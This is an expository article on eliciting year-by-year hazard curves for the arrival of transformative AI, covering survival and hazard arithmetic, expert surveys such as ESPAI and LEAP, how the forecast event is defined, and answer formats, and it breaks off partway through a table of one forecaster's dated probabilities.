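# Eliciting hazard curves for transformative AI: how to ask when it will arrive, year by year

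## What a hazard curve says that a single date does not

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and there are no past arrivals to estimate a rate from. People who need a forecast often use elicitation, which means asking experts or practiced forecasters structured questions and recording their answers as probabilities.

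Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from two surveys. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023, questions people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. Those who forecast when a milestone would be reached each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel that answers new questions every month and includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the American public.

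Forecasts of transformative AI are usually reported as a single date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, summarizes prediction markets and models based on computing power by their "central estimates", which it puts in the 2030s. Such a date is most often the median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Because the median is only one point in a wide range of possible dates, a planner can learn almost nothing from it about the next three years. A hazard curve provides that information by giving, for each future period, the chance that the event happens then if it has not happened before.

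### Cumulative probability, survival and hazard

The cumulative probability, F(t), is the chance that the event has happened by date t. It never falls as t increases. The survival probability, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the chance that the event has not happened by date t. The term "survival" comes from medical statistics, where the event is often a death. Here it means only that transformative AI has not arrived, and does not refer to whether people survive its arrival.

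The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given period if it has not happened before that period. For example, the hazard of death at age 100 is the chance that someone who has just turned 100 will die within the year, which is about one in three. The chance that a newborn will die at that age is tiny, because few newborns live to 100.

Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, stress that survival and hazard describe the same thing, so anyone who knows one for every date can work out the other. A hazard curve therefore holds no information that a complete cumulative curve lacks, but it plainly shows the chance of the event in each year if it has not already happened, which the cumulative curve tends to hide. Cumulative curves flatten as they near 100%, and a reader can easily take this to mean that the forecaster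 thinks the yearly chance is falling, when often there is just less probability left to add.

Clark and colleagues illustrate their methods with 825 women who had ovarian cancer. With that many patients, an analyst can estimate the hazard by counting the deaths in each period among those alive at its start. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so its hazard can't be estimated this way. The hazard for 2035 is instead the forecaster's current belief about how likely transformative AI is to arrive in 2035 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2034.

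### Converting one into the other

With yearly figures, the conversion from cumulative probability to hazard is a single division:

yearly hazard = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / S(t−1)

The numerator of the hazard for year t is the probability that the event happens in that year. The denominator is the probability that it has not happened before that year begins. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening by the end of year one, 25% by the end of year two and 40% by the end of year three.

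| Year | Cumulative probability at year's end | Points added | Survival probability at year's start | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 90% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 15 | 75% | 20% |

Years two and three each add 15 percentage points to the cumulative probability of arrival, but the hazard is higher in year three because those 15 points are divided by a smaller remaining probability.

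To go back the other way, multiply the chances of getting through each year:

F = 1 − the product of (1 − hazard)

The chance of arrival within the three years is 1 − (0.90 × 0.833 × 0.80) = 0.40, which matches the 40% the forecaster started with. Adding the three hazards gives 46.7%, which is too high, and the error grows with the number of years. Clark and colleagues use the same multiplication for patients. The chance of reaching day 45 without a relapse is the chance of reaching day 36 without one times the chance of then getting from day 36 to day 45 without one.

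Survey answers rarely come one year apart, so a formula for longer gaps is more useful in practice. The average continuous rate between two dates a and b is

average rate = ln[S(a)/S(b)] / (b − a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm turns the multiplication of yearly survival chances into addition, so that dividing by the number of years gives a proper average. Take an invented respondent who puts the event at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The average rates are 2.1% a year for the first five years, 3.9% for the next fifteen and 5.4% for the last thirty. Her three answers imply a hazard that climbs, though she may never have thought of it in those terms. They leave open what happens inside each stretch. All of the probability between years 5 and 20 could sit in year 19, and the average would be the same.

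A continuous rate is not quite a probability. *Do Insect Populations Die at Constant Rates as They Become Older?*, a study of insect deaths at different temperatures, spells this out: the continuous hazard counts risk per unit of time. It can even exceed 1. A rate of 2 per year corresponds to an 86% chance of the event within the year, by the conversion

yearly hazard = 1 − e^(−rate)

The yearly hazard and the continuous rate are nearly equal when both are low, but the gap between them grows as they rise. A continuous rate of 5% a year gives a yearly hazard of 4.9%, while the 20% yearly hazard in year three of the table corresponds to a continuous rate of 22.3%.

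ESPAI respondents give points on a cumulative curve and never state a hazard. Any yearly rate attached to their forecasts is therefore calculated from the published answers. Where those answers are medians across respondents, the curve drawn through them is not any one person's forecast.

### Two forecasts with the same median

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, both give a median date 12 years away. Ann thinks transformative AI has the same chance of arriving in any year that begins without it, a hazard of 5.6% a year. Ben gives a hazard of 1% a year for the first eight years and about 14% a year after that. Ann might believe that the field lacks one idea, which somebody could have next month or in thirty years. Ben might believe that arrival is unlikely until a long program of building chips and power stations is complete.

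| Chance of arrival within | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 3% |
| 8 years | 37% | 8% |
| 12 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 69% | 85% |

Ann's probability of transformative AI within three years is more than five times Ben's, but Ben's probability is higher over twenty years. A newspaper would still report that they agree. Which of them has the "shorter timeline" depends on how far ahead one looks.

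They would also revise their forecasts differently as time passed. If eight years went by without transformative AI, and neither learned anything else, Ann's median would still be 12 years away, as it was at the start, while Ben's would be four and a half years away.

A second number could distinguish Ann's forecast from Ben's without the whole curve. If they had also given the date by which they put the probability of arrival at 10%, Ann would have named a point less than two years away and Ben one just after year eight. A few well-chosen points recover much of the curve, but someone has to ask for them, and the report has to include them along with the median.

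### The shapes a hazard curve can take

Clark and colleagues sketch four shapes of hazard curve, each with a medical example. The hazard stays constant for healthy people, rises for leukemia patients, falls for patients recovering from surgery, and rises then falls for patients with tuberculosis. Each shape has a counterpart in beliefs about AI.

Ann's curve is constant. A rising curve suits someone who thinks that progress depends on inputs that accumulate, such as computing power or trained researchers, so that the field gets closer to success even in years when it doesn't succeed. Statisticians often write hazard curves in the Weibull form, S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ], where s stretches the curve along the time axis and κ sets its shape. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, stays constant if κ equals 1 and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 2 and a median of 12 years, the hazard starts near zero and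 rises by about one percentage point every year.

A peaked curve fits the view that the present surge of investment will either produce transformative AI within a decade or so or run out of money. People sometimes mistakenly infer a peaked hazard from a plot of the probability that transformative AI arrives in each calendar year. Forecasters often plot this probability, and it nearly always has a hump, but the hazard may not have one. In the Weibull example just given, the probability per year peaks about ten years out and then declines, while the hazard rises throughout.

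Falling curves are the least intuitive, because they mean that each year without an arrival makes arrival in the next year seem less likely. The usual reason is uncertainty about how hard the problem is. A forecaster might give even odds to two hypotheses, that the problem is easy, with a hazard of 20% a year, and that it is hard, with a hazard of 2%. Her hazard for year one is the average, 11%. If five years pass with no arrival, the easy hypothesis looks much less likely, and her hazard for year six is 6.8%. After five more such years, her hazard for year eleven is 4.1%. Her hazard falls, even though it is constant under each hypothesis, because she increasingly suspects that the problem is hard.

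*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes a closely related point about the risk that an AI agent fails as it works through a task. Analysts had fitted Weibull curves to agents' success rates, found κ below 1, and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. The paper objects that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, produces the same falling pattern. A falling curve alone therefore cannot show whether the hazard declines within a single case. This isn't a problem for the forecaster with two hypotheses, because the mixture is what she believes, but it is a problem when the curve combines different people's forecasts.

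In Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson treated the history of AI research as a series of trials, none of which had produced artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across the range of mental work) by the end of 2020. He based his forecast on those failures and deliberately used little other evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-Informative Priors* gives his central estimate as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 given none so far, or about half a percent a year on average. In a model like this, each failed trial lowers the chance that the next will succeed, but the hazard per calendar year need not fall. Davidson defined a trial in several ways. If a trial is a fixed amount of research or computing, the yearly hazard can rise if the number of trials completed each year grows.

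Some forecasters also think the event may never happen, so their cumulative curve levels off below 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it never happens and, assuming it eventually does, a constant hazard of 10% a year. Her overall hazard is 8% in the first year but falls to 3.3% by the twenty-first, because each year without the event makes it more likely that it will never happen. Her median is 9.3 years, compared with 6.6 if she gave no chance of never. If she put the chance of never above 50%, she would have no median, and anyone reporting a median for every forecaster would have to leave her out or make up a number. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from the early 2010s that let respondents answer, for each probability, with a year up to 5000 or by ticking a box marked "never".

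### Most likely year, median and mean

Transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could be a century away, so forecasts of its arrival tend to be skewed to the right, with most of the probability in the nearer years and a long, thin tail after them. In a skewed forecast, the three usual measures of a central date differ. The mode is the single most likely year, the median splits the probability in half, and the mean averages all the possible dates, weighted by probability, so the tail makes it later.

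Ann and Ben show how far apart the mode (the most likely year), median and mean can be. Ann's most likely year is the first, with a 5.6% chance, because arrival in any later year requires that it did not happen earlier. Her median is 12 years and her mean is nearly 18. Ben's most likely year is the ninth, his median is also 12 years and his mean is about 14. Clark and colleagues say that survival studies seldom report a mean because of skew. For a forecaster who allows for "never", the mean does not exist.

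Averaging across people produces the same pull. Across all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median answer for the 50% date was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a minority gave very late dates. The gap reflects the spread of opinion in the group rather than the shape of any one person's curve.

The best-known confusion of mode and median in AI forecasting concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI systems might automate AI research and progress to superintelligence, with the decisive steps in 2027. Many readers took the year in the title for the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying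 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication the median had moved later, he said, but nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as at or close to the most likely year. Scott Alexander had said much the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and admitted that changing the year would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means a cumulative probability of about 20% that things go at least that fast.

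The mode is easy to defend as the year for a scenario, since a story has to happen in some year and the mode is the most likely one. But stringing together most-likely choices is misleading, as Lifland noted on AXRP. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, so a scenario that follows the most likely course month by month will never include it. Yet the event is more likely than not to happen within two years.

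This confusion led several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, to report a large delay when AI Futures Project published a new model around the end of 2025. They compared the model's output with 2027, the year in the old title. The group objected that 2027 was a mode and the new figure was not. The new figure was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ noticeably from the median of the model's simulated arrival dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 instead overstates the delay by a year.

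Later in 2026 the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. In the same update, AI Futures Project disclosed that its authors had not all been forecasting the same thing. Some had assumed that no government would step in to slow AI down, while the published material implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays. The group settled on forecasting what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

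## Defining the event and the conditions attached to it

A hazard curve applies to one event under one set of assumptions about the rest of the world. If two people picture different events, the gap between their curves is weak evidence of how far they disagree about AI, and the average of the curves is a forecast of neither event. The forecasters at AI Futures Project turned out to be using different assumptions even though they work together on the same model. Survey respondents who have never met are even more likely to do so unless the question prevents it.

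### What a definition has to settle

Defining transformative AI as "able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did" is too vague for a survey question, so surveys use narrower stand-ins. ESPAI uses two, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL has arrived when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Under both definitions, which Grace and colleagues print in full, respondents should set aside work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption".

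Feasibility and adoption can be many years apart. Regulators, insurers and patients might take a long time to accept a machine that could replace surgeons. Someone planning for unemployment needs a curve for adoption, while someone worried about what an AI system could do inside a laboratory needs one for feasibility. "Feasible" also needs a definition. For its 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, ESPAI counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to. Under this definition, a milestone can be reached without anyone building the system, in which case nobody would observe the event.

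Definitions also differ in how much work they cover and how much the AI may cost to run. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored, reports that LEAP's spring 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. HLMI, by contrast, has to be cheaper than people. If the cost of running a given AI system halves every year, a system that first matches the experts at five times their cost will take another 2.3 years to match their price. The choice of cost limit alone can therefore shift a curve by that much.

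The AI Futures Project often defines a threshold by a hypothetical choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call an AI an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a similar threshold for research staff, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A hypothetical choice is convenient for respondents because it combines quality, speed and price into one judgment. But no company is likely to face the choice in that form, so someone will have to guess what it would have chosen.

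| Event | Work covered | Whom the AI must beat | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Below human cost | Not mentioned |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Human workers | Below human cost | Not mentioned |
| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | 90% of non-physical work | Top 10% of experts | Five times human cost | Excluded |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI research at one company | A team of the best human researchers | None stated | Not mentioned |

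Some forecasts leave the event undefined. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining what would count. The same review grades its predictions every year, and a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them to be graded correct.

### Tasks and occupations

The best evidence that definitions matter is that ESPAI respondents put HLMI and FAOL at least 69 years apart in every round with published results, even though the two sound like nearly the same event.

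| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The survey randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so the two groups should hold similar views about AI. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Their combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. Applying the average-rate formula to the published dates gives 2.9% a year for HLMI between the 10% and 50% points, and 0.7% a year for FAOL. These rates describe the combined forecasts rather than any one person's.

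The gap appears in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so it does not come from the curve fitting. Among people asked for the probability of the event within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The date 2116 is less certain than the gap, because the survey asked these respondents about nothing later than 50 years ahead, and the rest of their curve is extrapolated.

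Grace and colleagues call the result surprising. They reason that an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. If HLMI implies FAOL, then FAOL must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Survey respondents instead gave FAOL the lower chance. Nearly everyone saw only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but if the two groups held similar views, at least one group must have understood its question differently from the survey's designers.

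The paper names two differences between the questions besides their definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and only the FAOL question came after a series of questions about particular occupations.

The disruption clause can't explain much of the gap by itself. Suppose one person gave both of the median answers above and took HLMI and FAOL to be the same event. Her 2% for FAOL has to include every future in which science continues undisturbed and the event happens within 20 years, so the chance of undisturbed science multiplied by 30% can't exceed 2%. She would therefore have to think a major disruption at least 93% likely within 20 years. Jeffrey Heninger, who worked at AI Impacts during the two later surveys, also doubts the explanation in *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation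 of Labor*. He suspects that most respondents answering about FAOL never thought about disruptions.

The earlier questions are a better candidate explanation. People in the FAOL group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and dated that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached "all occupations". People in the HLMI group had dated four of the 39 milestones, most of which respondents expected within ten years. Heninger notes that respondents expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than any of those tasks. If people treat the examples as typical of the whole set, the two groups were imagining quite different amounts of work.

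People may also have read the words differently. A preprint of the ESPAI paper, which Heninger quotes, suggests that respondents might count physical work as part of an occupation but not of a task, or might think about adoption when the question mentions jobs. Heninger argues that the first explanation would imply that researchers expect robotics to need more than 50 years, even with help from very capable AI, to match the human hand. The second would imply that they expect employers to keep hiring people for more than 50 years to do jobs that machines could do better for less money. His best guess is only that the gap has something to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. He raises the possibility that they think of a task as narrow and well specified, while an occupation can also include responsibilities too broad or vague to count as tasks.

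An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the word (task or occupation), the disruption clause (present or absent) and the warm-up questions (about tasks or about occupations), and randomly assigning people to one of the eight combinations. If the people who answered the 2023 questions were split evenly, each version would have about 310 respondents. If the warm-up questions cause the gap, the dates will depend on them, whichever word the main question uses. If people read "task" narrowly, the gap will remain even when the clause and the warm-up questions are the same. Adding a version with an explicit statement that physical work counts would test the robotics explanation. Heninger proposes two simpler checks. One is to ask the same people both questions. The other, which needs no new survey, is to see whether people who happened to be asked about harder tasks also gave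 later dates for HLMI.

Until someone runs such a test, anyone citing ESPAI has to decide which curve to show. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both HLMI and FAOL. He argues for treating the questions as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling stops people from picking the date they prefer. But if the two groups had different events in mind, as seems likely, the pooled curve describes no event that anyone was forecasting. Showing both curves side by side, each with its definition, is safer.

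### Who decides that it has happened

A published benchmark score can settle some questions, but broad questions about the state of AI usually need a judge, such as a panel of experts. Forecasters then predict what the panel will say, and the organizers can score and reward them without an objective measurement. The LEAP team calls this intersubjective resolution. It caused trouble in LEAP's first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

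One question in that report described three states of the world at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can slowly unload a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Respondents had to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert gave 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented these figures as the chances that the scenarios would happen.

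Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argues in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress and that respondents could not say they expected less, so the list may have pulled their answers upward. A scenario can also be the best match of the three without coming true. The most serious objection is that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might put the chance of victory at 90%.

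The share of panelists a respondent expects to choose a scenario can differ from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%, while the single most likely share is 10%. Both are reasonable answers to the question, but neither matches her 20% probability. A scoring rule that penalizes squared errors rewards her for answering 26%, and one that penalizes absolute errors rewards her for answering 10%. A colleague who is certain that 26% of the panel will choose "rapid" would also answer 26%, despite holding a very different belief.

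One of the report's authors replied under Bouchard's post, adding that such replies are not the institute's official position. He defended the list of scenarios by saying that "best matching" includes progress slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and that the panel could understand this. He wrote that the question was deliberately simple and that LEAP's many other questions cover what it leaves out. He also defended reading the shares as probabilities, citing research on using a crowd's judgment to resolve questions, but agreed that the report should have made that step clear. On how much progress the slow scenario contains, he mentioned that some people thought that scenario had already happened.

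By early December 2025, as Bouchard records, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP* carried the same correction. The new wording is accurate, but the result is of little use for a hazard curve, because nobody can work out a respondent's probability from an expected share of votes alone.

Panel resolution can still work if the event is defined as a particular verdict by the panel. "Will more than half of the panelists surveyed in December 2030 choose the rapid scenario?" has a yes-or-no answer, so respondents can give it a probability and the organizers can score it. Asking this for each December from 2027 onward would give points on a cumulative curve, with the event dated to the first year in which a majority chooses that scenario. It also helps to ask respondents directly how likely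 they think rapid progress is. Nobody can score that answer, but it separates their view of AI from their view of the panel.

### What the forecast assumes about the world

Many forecasts carry a condition that readers often drop. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they called for a pause in frontier AI development. Lifland repeated the call three weeks later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable" but does want frontier development to be paced. The forecast therefore excludes a deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and colleagues are working to bring about and Amodei partly supports.

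Such a clause takes the risk of delay out of the curve. To put it back, a reader needs two more numbers:

F(t) = P(no slowdown) × F(t if no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × F(t if slowdown)

A hypothetical forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown before then, which would reduce the chance of arrival by that date to 10%. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. A company deciding how many people to hire needs this overall figure, while a government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60% and the 10%, because the difference between them is the effect a slowdown could have. ESPAI's clause about disruption also makes its forecasts conditional. It excludes wars and other disasters that would delay HLMI, so anyone using its curve for general planning should lower it somewhat.

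The word "assuming" is also ambiguous. It can mean "if slowing down were off the table" or "if it turns out that nobody slowed down". The two readings can give quite different probabilities, so a survey should specify which one is intended. Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance alarmingly or calmly over the next few years. Without interference, transformative AI arrives by 2030 with 80% probability in the alarming case and 20% in the calm one. Governments step in with 60% probability if progress is alarming and 10% if it is calm. With slowing down off the table, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 50%. If it turns out that no government stepped in by 2030, the chance is only 38%, because the lack of intervention is evidence that progress was calm. AI Futures Project in effect adopts the first reading by forecasting the fastest technically feasible development.

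Conditions also need their own resolution rule. If 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher and the leading labs have agreed to some modest limits, someone will have to decide whether the slowdown was "substantial". If it was, the forecast is void and is not scored, even if it looks wrong.

### A vague threshold or a measurable one

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that forecasters should accept some vagueness in exchange for relevance. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can't say at which step they entered it, but they were right to plan for it from below. His own threshold is the point at which AI brings civilization-scale changes, such as AI that could take over if its goals were wrong, that has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. He chose this point because most plans need to produce results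 before it. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

A reader objected that these milestones differ from one another and that each is vague in its own way. People could argue for years over whether AI "could take over", the reader wrote, and nobody has said how to tell permanent unemployability from ordinary unemployment. The milestones will also become less useful as they get closer, which was Ord's own complaint about AGI. Ord agreed that they are vague but knew of no precise substitute that would serve the same purpose. If planners used a verifiable event instead, such as AI being able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, they would also have to forecast how that event relates to the deadline that matters. The date would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with people for legal reasons unrelated to how powerful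 AI is.

Ord is right about the second forecast, and a rough threshold is good enough for his purpose, which is choosing what to work on over the coming decades. It is much less suitable for a hazard curve. If sensible judges could place the same event anywhere within a five-year band, the probability for a decade is still meaningful, but the hazard for a single year hardly is. The events used to illustrate the threshold may also happen years apart. Ord's own forecast requires AI that could take over and is also doubling the rate of progress, and requiring both gives a later date than accepting either. The practical answer is to elicit the curve for a measurable event and then ask each respondent how long before or after it they expect the vague threshold to be met. Ord's second forecast then appears in the results, where others can examine it.

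### A checklist for writing the event

1. Choose between capability and adoption. If the event is a capability, say whether a working system has to exist or whether it is enough that someone could build one.
2. State the work covered, as tasks or as whole jobs, and what fraction of it the AI must be able to do. Write "all" only if the last few percent matter to the decision.
3. Say whether physical work counts.
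4. Name the people whom the AI has to match, the year whose workers set the standard, and how reliable it must be.
5. Set a cost limit, and say whether it applies to running the system or also to building it.
6. Name the judge, the evidence and the date of the ruling. If the judge is a panel, ask for the probability of a stated verdict instead of the share of votes.
7. Say whether the event's date is when the capability first existed or when the judge confirmed it.
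8. Put the same conditions in every version of the question, and say how to tell whether each one has failed. Ask respondents how likely it is to hold, and what their curve would be if it didn't.
9. Keep the preceding questions the same for everyone, or vary them at random and report the difference.
10. Before the survey opens, ask a few people like the intended respondents to describe the event in their own words. AI Impacts tried out its new questions in interviews with computer science graduate students, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).
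11. Print the full definition, conditions included, next to the curve wherever it appears.

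## Choosing between dates, dated probabilities and whole curves

After defining the event, the organizers have to choose an answer format. A respondent can give dates for set probabilities, or probabilities for set dates. She can also say first whether the event will happen and then when, or give her whole distribution at once. Each format yields different points on the same cumulative curve, F(t). The format therefore determines which years of the hazard curve come from the respondent and which come from whoever interpolates between her answers.

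### Dates for given probabilities

The shortest question asks only for the median date. In LEAP's Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the AI evaluation group METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one date per group: 2030 for the median expert, 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the public.

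A median date fixes only the average hazard rate up to that date, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of years until then. If we count to the end of the median year, the rate is about 15% a year for experts, 26% for superforecasters and 6% for the public. These rates come from group medians and don't describe any single panelist's forecast. The experts' median of 2030 also doesn't show how they would divide the chance among the years before it, or what they would expect if 2030 passed without success.

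Asking for more percentiles helps a good deal. Müller and Bostrom established this approach for AI in 2012 and 2013, when they surveyed four groups of experts. They asked for the years by which high-level machine intelligence, which they defined differently from ESPAI, would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They summarized the answers as a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. With a median of 2040, the average hazard rate is 2.6% a year up to the median and 4.6% a year from there to 2075. With a median of 2050, the two rates are 1.9% and 6.4%. The hazard rises either way, but the size of the rise depends on where the median falls between 2040 and 2050, which the summary doesn't specify.

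Three percentiles can also reveal differences between people whose medians are close. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their dates for an Automated Coder, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The last two columns apply the average-rate formula to those dates.

| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Rate from 10% to 50% | Rate from 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
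| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 71% a year | 67% a year |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 29% a year | 7.7% a year |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 23% a year | 3.9% a year |

These are continuous rates, so Kokotajlo's 71% corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 51%. The three medians lie within 26 months of one another, but after the median Kokotajlo's rate is about 17 times Lifland's. Kokotajlo's rate barely falls after the median, while Lifland's drops to less than a fifth of its earlier level, as it would for someone who took a missed date as a sign that the problem is hard. The group's dates have moved earlier since August, but the example still shows how much two extra percentiles can add to a median.

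With percentile questions, the respondent's beliefs determine which dates the answers give. This is useful when nobody knows what range of dates to expect. It is inconvenient when a decision depends on a particular year, because the probability for that year has to be interpolated. The forecast also takes longer to check, because someone who gives 2047 as her median has not given a probability for 2030 that could be scored in 2030.

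Dates are harder to give for people who think the event may never happen. ESPAI collected its dates in plain text boxes. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the 2023 answers, the median date at which FAOL becomes 90% likely was 100 years away, and the mean was about a million years away. Some respondents must have typed enormous numbers, perhaps because they had no other way to say that they would never be 90% sure. Müller and Bostrom's "never" box avoids this problem with almost no extra effort.

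### Probabilities for given dates

ESPAI asked the other half of its respondents for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50. The median answers for HLMI were 10%, 30% and 50%. Treated as one curve, these imply average rates of 1.1% a year for the first decade, 2.5% for the second and 1.7% for the next twenty years, so the hazard appears to peak in the second decade. If the middle answer had been 25% instead of 30%, the rates would have been 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.0%, without that peak. People tend to answer in multiples of five or ten, so a peak of that size may only reflect rounding.

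The organizers also have to guess in advance which dates will be informative. For FAOL, the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%, so the three questions covered only the lowest tenth of the curve and the rest had to be extrapolated. No set of dates suits everyone when opinions differ widely. Roughly one respondent in seven put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, and roughly one in seven put it at 95% or more.

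A median answer of 0% implies a hazard of exactly zero for ten years, which few people who study AI would defend if pressed. Some respondents probably meant "very unlikely" and rounded down. For early years, it helps to accept decimals or odds such as 1 in 200.

Asking for probabilities by fixed dates suits planning better than asking for percentiles. The survey can use the dates that matter to the decision, and the answers can be scored as each date passes. A skeptic can give a low number. The dates should be calendar years that stay the same from one round to the next. ESPAI counts years from the date of each survey, so "within ten years" meant 2026 in the first round and 2033 in the 2023 round. Adamczewski points out that comparing rounds therefore requires a fitted curve, even when the wording hasn't changed. ESPAI's different horizons for HLMI (40 years) and FAOL (50 years) cause the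 same problem within a single round.

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also shifts the answers themselves, with fixed years producing later forecasts. One response is to put both kinds of question to the same person. Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, did this with its own members. Each gave the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. AGI meant passing a demanding Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from people, and forecasters had instructions to read the definition "in spirit". The forecaster labeled F4 supplied these six points:

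| Date | Chance of AGI by then | Average rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | |
| 2030 | 26% | 3.9% a year |
| 2039 | 50% | 4.4% a year |
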